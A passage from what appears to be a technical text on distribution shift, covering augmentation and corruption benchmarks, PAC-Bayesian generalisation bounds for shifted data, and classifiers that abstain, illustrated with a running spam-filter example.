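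Across networks trained with 512 combinations of simple operations, a smaller distance between the training augmentations and a corruption went with a lower error for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Removing a benchmark's own operations from training therefore doesn't make it a test of unfamiliar distortions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur without having seen it.

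Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the strength of the new corruptions until both benchmarks were about equally hard for a network with default training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random squares of the image.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% |
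| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian give nearly equal improvements on ImageNet-C, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the dissimilar corruptions, the improvement falls to 5.3 points for AugMix and 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. So some robustness carries over to new corruptions, and more carries over when the alterations used in training are varied, probably because a wide range is more likely to include something close to the new corruption.

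### Gains on noise, losses in fog

Augmentation can also make a network less accurate on other distortions. Yin and colleagues explain many of these losses in terms of frequency. The low frequencies of a picture are its gradual changes in brightness, such as from sky to ground, and the high frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels. Pixel noise has a much larger share of its energy in high frequencies than natural pictures do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over the five strengths of each corruption.

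| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Yin and colleagues found that networks could classify half of the ImageNet test pictures correctly from fine, high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people. Noise makes this detail unreliable, so a network trained on noisy pictures relies more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast distort.

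Frequency predicts some of the trade-offs, but matching an augmentation's frequencies to those of a corruption is not enough to make it useful. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images hold most of their information in the low ones.

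### Choosing the strength

The best setting for the amount of noise or blending depends on the shift. In 2026 experiments, Hanselle and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 corruptions of medium strength. They compared three ways of choosing settings: by accuracy on clean images, on other kinds of corruption, or on the same kind as in the test. The table gives the test errors.

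| Method | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other kinds | Chosen on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Best combination by the same rule | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

When clean images were used for selection, Gaussian noise brought almost no gain, and the combination that looked best did worse than Wasserstein DRO alone. Selecting on corrupted images worked much better, even when the corruptions were of a different kind.

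Noise can help outside vision too. Hanselle and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of which chatbot answers are more helpful, and tested it on judgements of which are more harmless. ERM's error was 49.0%, about the same as guessing. Adding Gaussian noise to the numerical representations of the texts lowered it to 38.8%. They chose the settings using only the helpfulness data.

### Newer benchmarks for models trained on the web

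*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to corrupted images. But ImageNet-C no longer reliably tests how models handle unfamiliar distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that large web image datasets already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a model trained on them may score well because it has seen these distortions before.

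The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches from other photographs. ResNet-50 scored 81.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures but 19.9% on LAION-C, even though LAION-C has only 16 categories. The best of the tested models, a large vision network called EVA, scored 89.8% on ImageNet and 67.5% on LAION-C. The best of 19 human observers scored 55.2% on LAION-C, and the average was 47.0%. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but newer models have since replaced them.

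Li, Klein and colleagues also trained one model on the exact distortions in the benchmark. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the distorted pictures still contain enough information for a much better score. As in the older experiments, knowing the distortion in advance made a large difference.

A model can score highly without recognising the object. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and some models apparently identify it from the background that remains visible. This method would fail if the object appeared in an unusual setting.

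### Breaking a spurious correlation

Augmentation can also target a misleading feature directly. In the bulk-mailing example, the service matches the label for 95% of messages and the text for 80%, so ERM relies on the service. Now suppose the provider assigns a random service to a share $q$ of its training messages and keeps their labels. The service then matches the label with probability

$$0.95(1-q)+0.5q=0.95-0.45q .$$

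Once $q$ exceeds one third, this falls below 80%, and ERM switches to the text. The filter's error rate then stays at 20% however the service's correlation with the label changes, including after the reversal that gave the old filter an error rate of 95%.

Placing birds on random backgrounds applies the same idea to pictures. Group DRO and last-layer retraining need real examples of waterbirds on land, but augmentation can create them from waterbirds on water. However, someone has to know that the background may vary and be able to change it without changing the bird. Poor cut-outs could leave traces around the edge that a network learns to use instead. And if another misleading feature, such as the time of sending, matched the label for 90% of messages, randomising the service would only make ERM rely on the time.

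Removing a feature also reduces accuracy when the correlation persists. If the service keeps its old customers, the provider's error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Erasing the ink around skin lesions could likewise lower accuracy where doctors still draw it.

### When the alteration changes the answer

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues note that ordinary augmentation assumes that the altered examples keep their class. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Suppose the two digits are equally common and a developer turns half of each upside down, keeping the labels. Half of the 6-shaped pictures are then labelled 6 and the other half 9. No classifier can do better than guessing on the augmented data, and ERM doesn't favour the correct answer. If the developer turns only a quarter of each digit upside down, three quarters of the 6-shaped pictures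 are still labelled correctly. The most accurate classifier is unchanged, but training with cross-entropy makes it only 75% confident.

Blending can go wrong in the same way. If inputs at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line belong to classes A, B and C, an equal blend of the inputs at 0 and 2 lies at position 1. Mixup labels this blend "half A, half C", although the correct label is B. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a variant of mixup that adapts the blending to avoid such collisions.

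In the example of the two Finnish worlds, an augmentation rule supplies labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. It can therefore help where ERM has no information, but a wrong rule does damage. More training data from $P$ can't correct the rule, because those data contain no such inputs.

### Training data from generative models

Developers can use a neural network to make alterations that are too complicated to write down as a rule. Two early examples in Mintun and colleagues' comparison are Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in other artistic styles, and DeepAugment, which distorts a network's internal representation of a picture. Both helped less on dissimilar corruptions. Stylized-ImageNet improved on default training by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.9 on the second benchmark, and DeepAugment by 11.5 and 6.7. The decision-flipping images that worked most consistently for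 Delzer and Bender are a more recent example.

The mail provider could have a language model translate its English mail into Finnish, or write new Finnish messages from scratch. Messages produced this way follow some distribution $G$. The provider can make the sampling margin as small as it likes by generating more messages, but this bounds only the error on $G$. For a million filters and ten million independently generated messages, the margin is 0.09 percentage points.

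The error on real Finnish mail can be much higher, because real Finnish spam may not look like translated English spam and because the labels may be wrong. A translated message keeps the label of the English original, although Finnish users may want a newsletter that English-speaking users report. When a model writes the messages, each label is whatever the provider asked for, even if the message doesn't match it. Occasional random mismatches do limited harm, but if the model writes every "wanted" message in polite, formal prose, a filter may learn to let polite spam through.

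Generated data can escape the impossibility argument only if the generator draws on information beyond the provider's English mail. A generator trained only on that mail would be the same in both Finnish worlds, and so would any filter trained on its output. A language model trained on a lot of Finnish text, including complaints about spam, draws on evidence that the provider lacks. The provider can check how good that evidence is by testing the finished filter on real mail. If it labels 500 Finnish messages and uses them only for this test, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the observed one.

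## PAC-Bayesian bounds and how they are extended to shifted data

The margin in the union bound grows with the size of the hypothesis class, which makes the bound useless for neural networks. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the margin depends on how far training moves the model from a starting point fixed in advance. Such bounds can give meaningful guarantees even for large networks. Researchers have therefore tried to extend them to test data that differ from the training data, but every extension needs some information about the shift.

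### A distribution over classifiers

Before looking at any mail, the provider assigns a probability to each filter in its class. This distribution is the prior, $\pi$. After training, the provider may choose any distribution over the filters as the posterior, $\rho$. Despite the names, it doesn't have to derive $\rho$ from $\pi$ by Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess.

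The posterior defines a randomised classifier, also called the Gibbs classifier. For each new message it draws a filter from $\rho$ and returns that filter's label. Its risk is the average risk of the filters, $L_P(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[L_P(h)]$, and its training error $\hat L(\rho)$ is the average of their training errors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior:

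$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\Big].$$

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, restate the standard theorem, which David McAllester proved and Andreas Maurer improved. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$L_P(\rho)\le\hat L(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

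With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so a training error of 2% gives a bound of about 18%.

With the provider's million filters and a uniform prior, a posterior that always uses one filter has a divergence of $\ln 2^{20}=13.9$. The margin is then 3.3 points, slightly worse than the 2.9 from the union bound. If 1,024 filters do equally well and the posterior spreads its probability evenly over them, the divergence falls to 6.9 and the margin to 2.8 points.

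### The proof

The main step is an inequality known as the Donsker–Varadhan or change-of-measure inequality. For any function $\varphi$ of the classifier,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\varphi(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

We can prove it by rewriting the average over the prior as an average over the posterior with weights $\pi(h)/\rho(h)$, then using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Enabe and Provasi point out that importance weighting applies the same principle to the data instead of the classifiers.

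The divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$ is $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. Let $\varphi(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h)\|L_P(h))$. For any fixed filter, Maurer showed that the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over possible samples is at most $2\sqrt n$.
2. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit applies to the average over filters drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, the sample at hand keeps that average below $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
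3. The change-of-measure inequality then limits the average of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(h)\|L_P(h))$ under every posterior to $(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$.
4. Because $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(\rho)\|L_P(\rho))$ has the same limit. The theorem follows from $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge 2(a-b)^2$.

The last inequality is loose when errors are rare. If we skip it and solve for $L_P(\rho)$ numerically, the bound in the example falls from 18% to 10%.

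Most people want to use a single classifier rather than a random one. One option is the majority vote, weighted by the posterior. Whenever the vote is wrong, classifiers with at least half of the posterior weight are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the randomised classifier, or 20% in the example. Another option is to draw one filter from the posterior and keep it. Atbir and colleagues describe disintegrated bounds for this case, in which the log ratio $\ln(\rho(h)/\pi(h))$ for the drawn filter replaces the divergence.

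### The divergence as a regulariser

The theorem holds for every posterior at once, so a learner may search for the posterior with the lowest bound. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, work this out for linear classifiers. The prior is a normal distribution over weight vectors, centred on zero with variance 1 in each direction. The posterior has the same shape but is centred on a vector $w$, and its majority vote is the ordinary linear classifier with weights $w$. The divergence is then $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, and minimising a close relative of the standard bound means minimising

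$$\Omega\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi\Big(-y_i\frac{w\cdot x_i}{\|x_i\|}\Big)+\tfrac12\|w\|^2 ,$$

where $\Omega$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The first is the expected number of training mistakes by the randomised classifier, which is a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss.

Lengthening $w$ doesn't change the majority vote, but it makes the random draws agree with it more often. For a correctly classified message whose input has a cosine of 0.1 with $w$, a randomly drawn classifier is wrong 31% of the time if $w$ has length 5, and less than 0.1% of the time if $w$ has length 32. The same increase in length raises the divergence from 12.5 to about 500. The best length balances the lower error against the higher divergence.

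### Bounds for neural networks

If the prior and posterior over a network's parameters are both normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$, centred on $\theta_0$ and $\theta$, the divergence between them is $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the divergence, but the network must still predict well after random changes of that size to its parameters.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found a posterior that met both needs. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) describes the resulting bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for deep networks. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks had about 470,000 weights and learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With 55,000 training images, a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of about 5,100, the bound was 16%, while the test error was 3.4%. Wilson's bounds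 for models with billions of parameters came later.

Much of the later improvement comes from better priors. The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it can depend on others, so a common approach is to train it on half of the data and compute the bound on the other half. Atbir and colleagues do this with $\sigma^2=10^{-6}$. At that variance, moving the parameter vector a distance of 0.03 from the prior gives a divergence of about 500, so nearly all the learning has to happen while training the prior.

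This makes the bound resemble a test on held-out data. If the provider trains the prior on 5,000 messages and the posterior stays equal to the prior, the margin on the other 5,000 is 2.8 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.7 points for a single network tested on those other 5,000. The PAC-Bayesian bound is preferable, despite its larger margin, only if the second half of the data improves the network.

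Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) say in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* that bounds are often still vacuous when every weight of a deep network has its own distribution. They freeze the network and put a posterior only on a small correction to its output.

### The divergence compares classifiers, not data

$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ compares two distributions over classifiers, and the test data appear nowhere in the formula. It therefore does not measure distribution shift, although the same divergence is used for that purpose in robust training. Suppose the provider's posterior always uses the filter that sorts mail by its bulk-mailing service. If the service's customers change from spammers to banks, the filter's error rate rises from 5% to 95%, but the divergence, the training error and the bound stay the same.

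The proof uses the assumption in its first step, to show that the training error of a fixed filter concentrates around its risk $L_P(h)$. The remaining steps only extend this result from fixed filters to the posterior. PAC-Bayesian bounds therefore give a smaller margin than the union bound, but they still guarantee accuracy only on $P$.

### Two filters that disagree

Germain and colleagues extend the bound by drawing two classifiers independently from the posterior. Two quantities matter, for any distribution $D$ over messages:

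- the disagreement $d_D$, the probability that the two classifiers give different labels;
- the joint error $e_D$, the probability that both are wrong.

With two possible labels, exactly one of the classifiers is wrong when they disagree. The expected number of wrong classifiers is therefore $d_D+2e_D$. It is also twice the risk of the randomised classifier, so

$$L_D(\rho)=\tfrac12 d_D+e_D .$$

Subtracting this identity for $P$ from the one for $Q$ gives the disagreement bound:

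$$L_Q(\rho)\le L_P(\rho)+\tfrac12\,|d_Q-d_P|+\lambda_\rho,\qquad \lambda_\rho=|e_Q-e_P| .$$

Disagreement doesn't depend on the true labels, so the provider can estimate it from unlabelled test mail. The provider can't estimate $\lambda_\rho$ this way, because checking whether both filters are wrong requires the true labels.

Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to the filter that uses the text and the one that uses the bulk-mailing service, and the relation between the service feature and the label then reverses.

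| | Training mail | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the randomised classifier | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| Disagreement | 11.5% | 38.5% |
| Joint error | 6.75% | 38.25% |

The provider sees the disagreement rise by 27 points. Adding half of this to the training risk gives 26%, which is a useful warning but less than half the true error rate. The true rate is 31.5 points higher, and this difference is $\lambda_\rho$. If every draw from the posterior were the service filter, two draws would never disagree, and the estimate would stay at 5% while the true error rate was 95%.

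The bound resembles that of Ben-David and colleagues, but it averages the difference in disagreement over pairs of classifiers instead of taking the worst pair. The average never exceeds the worst case and is easier to compute. However, $\lambda_\rho$ depends on the posterior, unlike the corresponding term in the older bound, so an algorithm that minimises the other terms may increase $\lambda_\rho$ unnoticed. One of the algorithms proposed by Germain and colleagues minimises those terms, and they assume that $\lambda_\rho$ is negligible.

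### A density ratio on the joint error only

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, avoid this problem by measuring the disagreement directly on the test inputs and using the training data only for the joint error. If no example that occurs in training is more than $B$ times as probable in testing, then $e_Q\le B\,e_P+\eta$. Here $\eta$ covers test examples that never occur in training, and it is at most their share of the test distribution. Inserting this into the identity gives the density-ratio bound:

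$$L_Q(\rho)\le\tfrac12 d_Q+B\,e_P+\eta .$$

Suppose business mail rises from 5% to 50% of messages, so that $B=10$. If the filters disagree on 6% of messages both before and after the shift and have a joint training error of 1%, their training risk is half the disagreement plus the joint error, or $3+1=4\%$. The simple guarantee for a capped density ratio multiplies this risk by ten and gives 40%. The density-ratio bound multiplies only the joint error by ten and gives $3+10=13\%$. If the posterior always uses the same classifier, the disagreement is zero and the joint error equals the risk, so the two guarantees coincide.

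A more general version replaces $B\,e_P$ with $\big(\mathbb{E}_P[w^q]\big)^{1/q}e_P^{\,1-1/q}$, where $w$ is the density ratio and $q>1$. It can give a tighter bound when the largest ratio is extreme but rare. With $q=2$, the first factor is the square root of the second moment from importance weighting, which is 2.3 for the provider. The total in the example is then 26%, so the version with the largest ratio $B$ is tighter there. The $q=2$ version would be tighter for joint errors above about 5%.

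The provider has to know $B$ and $\eta$ to use the bound as a guarantee. It can estimate both from unlabelled inputs under covariate shift, but otherwise it needs labelled test mail. The reversal of the bulk-mailing feature is not a covariate shift. It makes some combinations of service and label 19 times as frequent, and $19\times6.75\%$ is already more than 100%.

Sampling error adds to the bound too. Germain and colleagues' version for finite samples increases the joint-error term by at least

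$$\frac{B\,(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta))}{n}.$$

With $B=10$, 10,000 training messages and a divergence of 500, this is about 100 percentage points. With a divergence of 5, the joint-error term rises from 10% to about 16% at best, so the bound is still usable. The bound for shifted data therefore leaves much less room for learning than the ordinary bound does.

The bound is easier to use for training, because $B$ and $\eta$ don't depend on the posterior, so a learner can ignore $\eta$ and tune $B$ like any other setting. For linear classifiers, Germain and colleagues' algorithm DALC minimises a weighted sum of the disagreement on test inputs, the joint error on training examples and $\|w\|^2$. The disagreement on a single input is 50% at the boundary between the classes and falls to 4% where $w\cdot x/\|x\|=2$, so DALC favours a boundary in a gap between clusters of test inputs,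 even if this causes a few training errors. This helps when each cluster has one label. That label can't be determined from the test inputs, so DALC would return the same filter in both worlds of the Finnish example.

In their experiments, DALC did better than their earlier algorithm, which was based on disagreement and training risk. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) classify both approaches, like most of the bounds they list, as containing a term that one can't estimate.

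### Guarantees for the worst fraction of cases

The provider may know only that no message will become more than $1/\alpha$ times as frequent. Its worst-case risk is then the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Mhammedi and colleagues proved a PAC-Bayesian bound on it in 2020, which Atbir and colleagues restate. Let $\hat C$ be the CVaR on the training sample, after averaging each example's loss over the posterior, and let $K$ be the divergence plus a small logarithmic term. Leaving out a minor term, the average CVaR of classifiers drawn from the posterior is at most

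$$\hat C+\sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat C\,K}{5\alpha n}}+\frac{27\,K}{5\alpha n}.$$

The sample size appears only as $\alpha n$, because roughly that many examples determine the average over the worst fraction.

For error rates, the provider can get a guarantee more simply by dividing the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound by $\alpha$, since $L_Q\le L_P/\alpha$ for every classifier. The table compares the two methods for 10,000 messages, $\alpha=0.2$, a training error of 2% and a training CVaR of 10%.

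| Divergence | Ordinary bound | Ordinary bound divided by $\alpha$ | CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 15% | 22% |
| 500 | 10% | 50% | Over 100% |

The CVaR bound is more useful for losses that take many values. If every example has a loss of 0.3, the CVaR is 0.3, but dividing the average by 0.2 gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

### Guarantees for subgroups

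Atbir and colleagues extend the idea from single examples to groups. The adversary may multiply any group's share by at most $1/\alpha$, and the user can also limit the f-divergence of the new shares from the original ones. They call the worst-case risk under these limits a constrained f-entropic risk measure. The second limit can lower the risk, but the margin depends only on $\alpha$.

Suppose there are $G$ groups, and group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the training distribution and $n_g$ examples in the sample. Write $R(h)$ for the worst-case risk of a classifier drawn once from the posterior, $\hat R(h)$ for the same quantity on the sample, and $D$ for the log ratio $\ln(\rho(h)/\pi(h))$, or zero if that is negative. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

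$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^G p_g\,\frac{D+\ln(2G\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{2\alpha n_g}} .$$

For 9,500 private and 500 business messages, with $D=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the margin is 13.5 percentage points. This covers any future mix in which business mail makes up at most half the total. Filter A misclassifies 1% of private and 21% of business mail in the sample, so its worst-case training error is 11%, and adding the margin gives a bound of 24.5%.

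The provider can get a tighter bound from an intermediate step of the proof, which bounds the risk of each group separately. The margins are 3.2 points for private mail and 13.2 for business mail. An equal mix of the two has a margin of 8.2 points, which brings the bound for filter A down to about 19%. Combining the separate margins this way never gives a worse bound than the formula, but the formula gives the learner a single expression to minimise.

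Atbir and colleagues prove another bound for reweightings of individual examples. Its margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows as $1/\alpha$. The bound applies to the average worst-case risk on new samples of the same size. For CVaR, this average can be lower than the true CVaR but never higher, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than that of Mhammedi and colleagues.

Their training algorithm minimises any of these bounds directly.

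1. Train the centre of the prior on half of the training data.
2. Start the posterior at the same centre. For each small batch from the other half, draw a network from the posterior and find the worst permitted reweighting of its losses.
3. Compute the bound from this worst-case loss and the log ratio, and move the posterior's centre in the direction that lowers it.
4. After the last pass, draw one network and return it together with its bound.

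They tested this on small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, using CVaR and treating each class as a group. In the four datasets they report, the rarest class made up between 1% and 8% of the examples. The bound for classes was the lowest of the three when $\alpha$ was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3. It also led to the best F-scores, which combine how many cases of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. Their bound for single examples was generally lower than or close to that of Mhammedi and colleagues.

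These bounds apply to a rescaled cross-entropy, not to error rates. The second stage of training used a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, so the posterior can hardly have moved from the prior. Users also can't choose $\alpha$ by minimising the bound, because it is always lowest at $\alpha=1$, which allows for no shift and did not give the best F-score.

### Adding a Wasserstein radius

All the bounds based on density ratios either fail for messages that never occur in training or treat them as errors. Herceg and Antunes instead assume that the test distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training distribution. They study controllers, such as the software that keeps a machine on course. Engineers often train controllers in simulation and then use them in the real world. Each data point is a sequence of disturbances, and the loss measures how badly the controller performs under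 it.

Let $K_h$ be the Lipschitz constant (the steepest slope) of controller $h$'s loss. The proof has three steps.

1. By the Lipschitz inequality behind Wasserstein training, $L_Q(h)\le L_P(h)+K_h r$ for every $Q$ within the radius.
2. Averaging over the posterior gives the same inequality with the average of $K_h$.
3. An ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound limits the average of $L_P(h)$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior therefore satisfies

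$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{W(P,Q)\le r}L_Q(h)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\big[\hat L(h)+K_h r\big]+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\sigma_h^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}} .$$

The loss may be unbounded, but its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma_h$ is at most $\tfrac12$, and the last term is almost the same as in the standard theorem. The penalty $K_h r$ differs between controllers, so minimising the bound favours controllers that react gradually to disturbances. Earlier PAC-Bayesian work on control used f-divergences, which gave every controller the same penalty.

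The 0-1 loss has no finite $K_h$, so to apply the theorem to the spam filter, we can replace this loss with a ramp loss. The ramp loss is 1 for every mistake, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is never lower than the 0-1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate. For a linear filter with a weight vector of length 1, $K_h=1/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=0.02$, the shift adds 4 percentage points to the bound, and correct answers with a margin below 0.5 count as partial mistakes.

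The randomised linear classifier of Germain and colleagues offers another solution, because its error changes smoothly with the input even though each individual classifier's error jumps. If all inputs have length 1, the error probability is $\Phi(-y\,w\cdot x)$, and its slope is at most $\|w\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\|w\|$. The following figures assume 10,000 training messages, a radius of 0.01, and $y\,w\cdot x = 0.5\,\|w\|$ for every input.

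| Length of $w$ | Training error | Sampling margin | Penalty for the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points | 5.8% |
| 32 | Near 0% | 16 points | 13 points | 29% |

A short weight vector now helps in two ways: it keeps the posterior close to the prior and makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in the input. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than Herceg and Antunes's because the adversary must choose one distribution for the whole posterior, as would be the case for a filter in use, rather than a different one for each classifier drawn.

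Both versions require the user to supply the radius and assume that no message changes its label as it moves. A small radius may cover a few changed characters, depending on how the filter represents text. Finnish mail could easily lie at a distance of 1, where the penalty is about 200 points even for the shorter weight vector.

### Learned weights and dependent data

Under covariate shift, the provider can also combine PAC-Bayesian bounds with importance weighting. In Enabe and Provasi's method, a network learns the density ratio under two constraints that the true ratio satisfies. The weights must average 1, and the weighted averages of chosen features in the training data must match their plain averages in the test data. A penalty on the weights' second moment discourages extreme weights.

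A PAC-Bayesian bound then limits the sampling error but not the bias from wrong weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, that bias is at most the average absolute difference between the learned and the true ratio, so weights that are off by 0.1 on average could produce a bias of up to 10 percentage points. The provider doesn't know the true ratio, and many wrong ratios satisfy the constraints.

The standard theorem applies to one sample size chosen in advance. If a provider recomputes the bound during training as mail arrives and stops when the result looks good, the 95% confidence guarantee no longer applies. Enabe and Provasi also give an anytime version that holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, with a margin that is larger only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln n}$.

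In their tests, the learned weights gave a lower error rate on the test distribution than unweighted ERM and older methods of estimating the ratio. In one case, the fixed-size bound held less often than it should have. How often it held in each split of the data varied with the amount of label shift in that split, and label shift violates the covariate-shift assumption.

Time series are harder still because successive observations depend on each other. Huang and colleagues prove a version of the disagreement bound for such data, but it still contains $\lambda_\rho$. Their forecasting method uses a related measure of disagreement to decide how strongly to restrain updates to the small correction of the frozen network. It computes this measure from recent inputs, before the outcomes are known. Restraining updates this way made forecasts more accurate and more stable under both covariate and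 concept shift, but the method doesn't rely on the bound as a guarantee.

### Which bounds are tight enough to use

PAC-Bayesian bounds are now tight enough to be informative for data from the training distribution, especially with a prior trained on part of the data. They are also informative under moderate reweighting if the divergence is small. In the example with $\alpha=0.2$ and a divergence of 10, the 15% limit could help a provider decide whether a filter is safe to keep.

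Held-out data would give a slightly tighter limit. If the provider tests a finished filter on 10,000 fresh messages from the training distribution and finds 2% errors, the same $\mathrm{kl}$ calculation gives an upper limit of 2.4%, or 12% after dividing by 0.2. The PAC-Bayesian bound is preferable mainly when labelled examples are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

I would treat the other extensions as guarantees only if the limit on the shift comes from outside the data, such as from a contract that fixes the share of business mail or a physical limit on disturbances. A result that uses an estimated density ratio or a guessed radius is only as reliable as that estimate or guess, and the disagreement bound leaves out whatever $\lambda_\rho$ contains. These methods may still produce better classifiers, since a training objective can be useful without being a tight bound.

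## Abstaining, or testing for a shift, instead of predicting everywhere

A filter that labels every message has to guess about the Finnish mail, but one that can abstain can leave that mail for a person to sort. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they concern classifiers that label every input. However, a filter could meet any limit on errors by abstaining on every message, so a useful guarantee also has to limit how often the filter abstains.

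### Errors on new mail, refusals on ordinary mail

No method can limit refusals on the new mail itself, since all of it might be Finnish. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, instead limit refusals on mail from the training distribution. Their learner gets $n$ labelled messages from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled messages from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to answer. If $f$ gives the correct label of every message, the two quantities to keep small are

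$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S\text{ and }h(x)\ne f(x)],\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S].$$

The learner has to succeed for every $P$ and $Q$, even if they have no messages in common. This model, called PQ learning, assumes that $f$ belongs to the hypothesis class and doesn't change between training and testing.

The error rate $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the fraction of all new messages, including refused ones, that the filter mislabels. If the filter refuses 98% of new messages and mislabels the rest, $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is only 2%, even though every label it gave was wrong.

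The learner must have the new mail before it selects which messages to abstain on. Otherwise a spammer could find one message that the filter mislabels and send it a million times. The provider therefore has to sort mail in batches, or go back later and flag messages it has already delivered.

### Refusing where classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

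1. Train $h$ by ERM on the labelled messages.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with $h$ on every training message, find the one that disagrees with it on the most new messages, leaving out those already refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new messages, refuse every message on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is another ERM problem. The learner takes $n+1$ copies of each training message, labelled by $h$, adds one copy of each remaining new message with the opposite of $h$'s label, and minimises the number of errors. The learner refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new messages in each round, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

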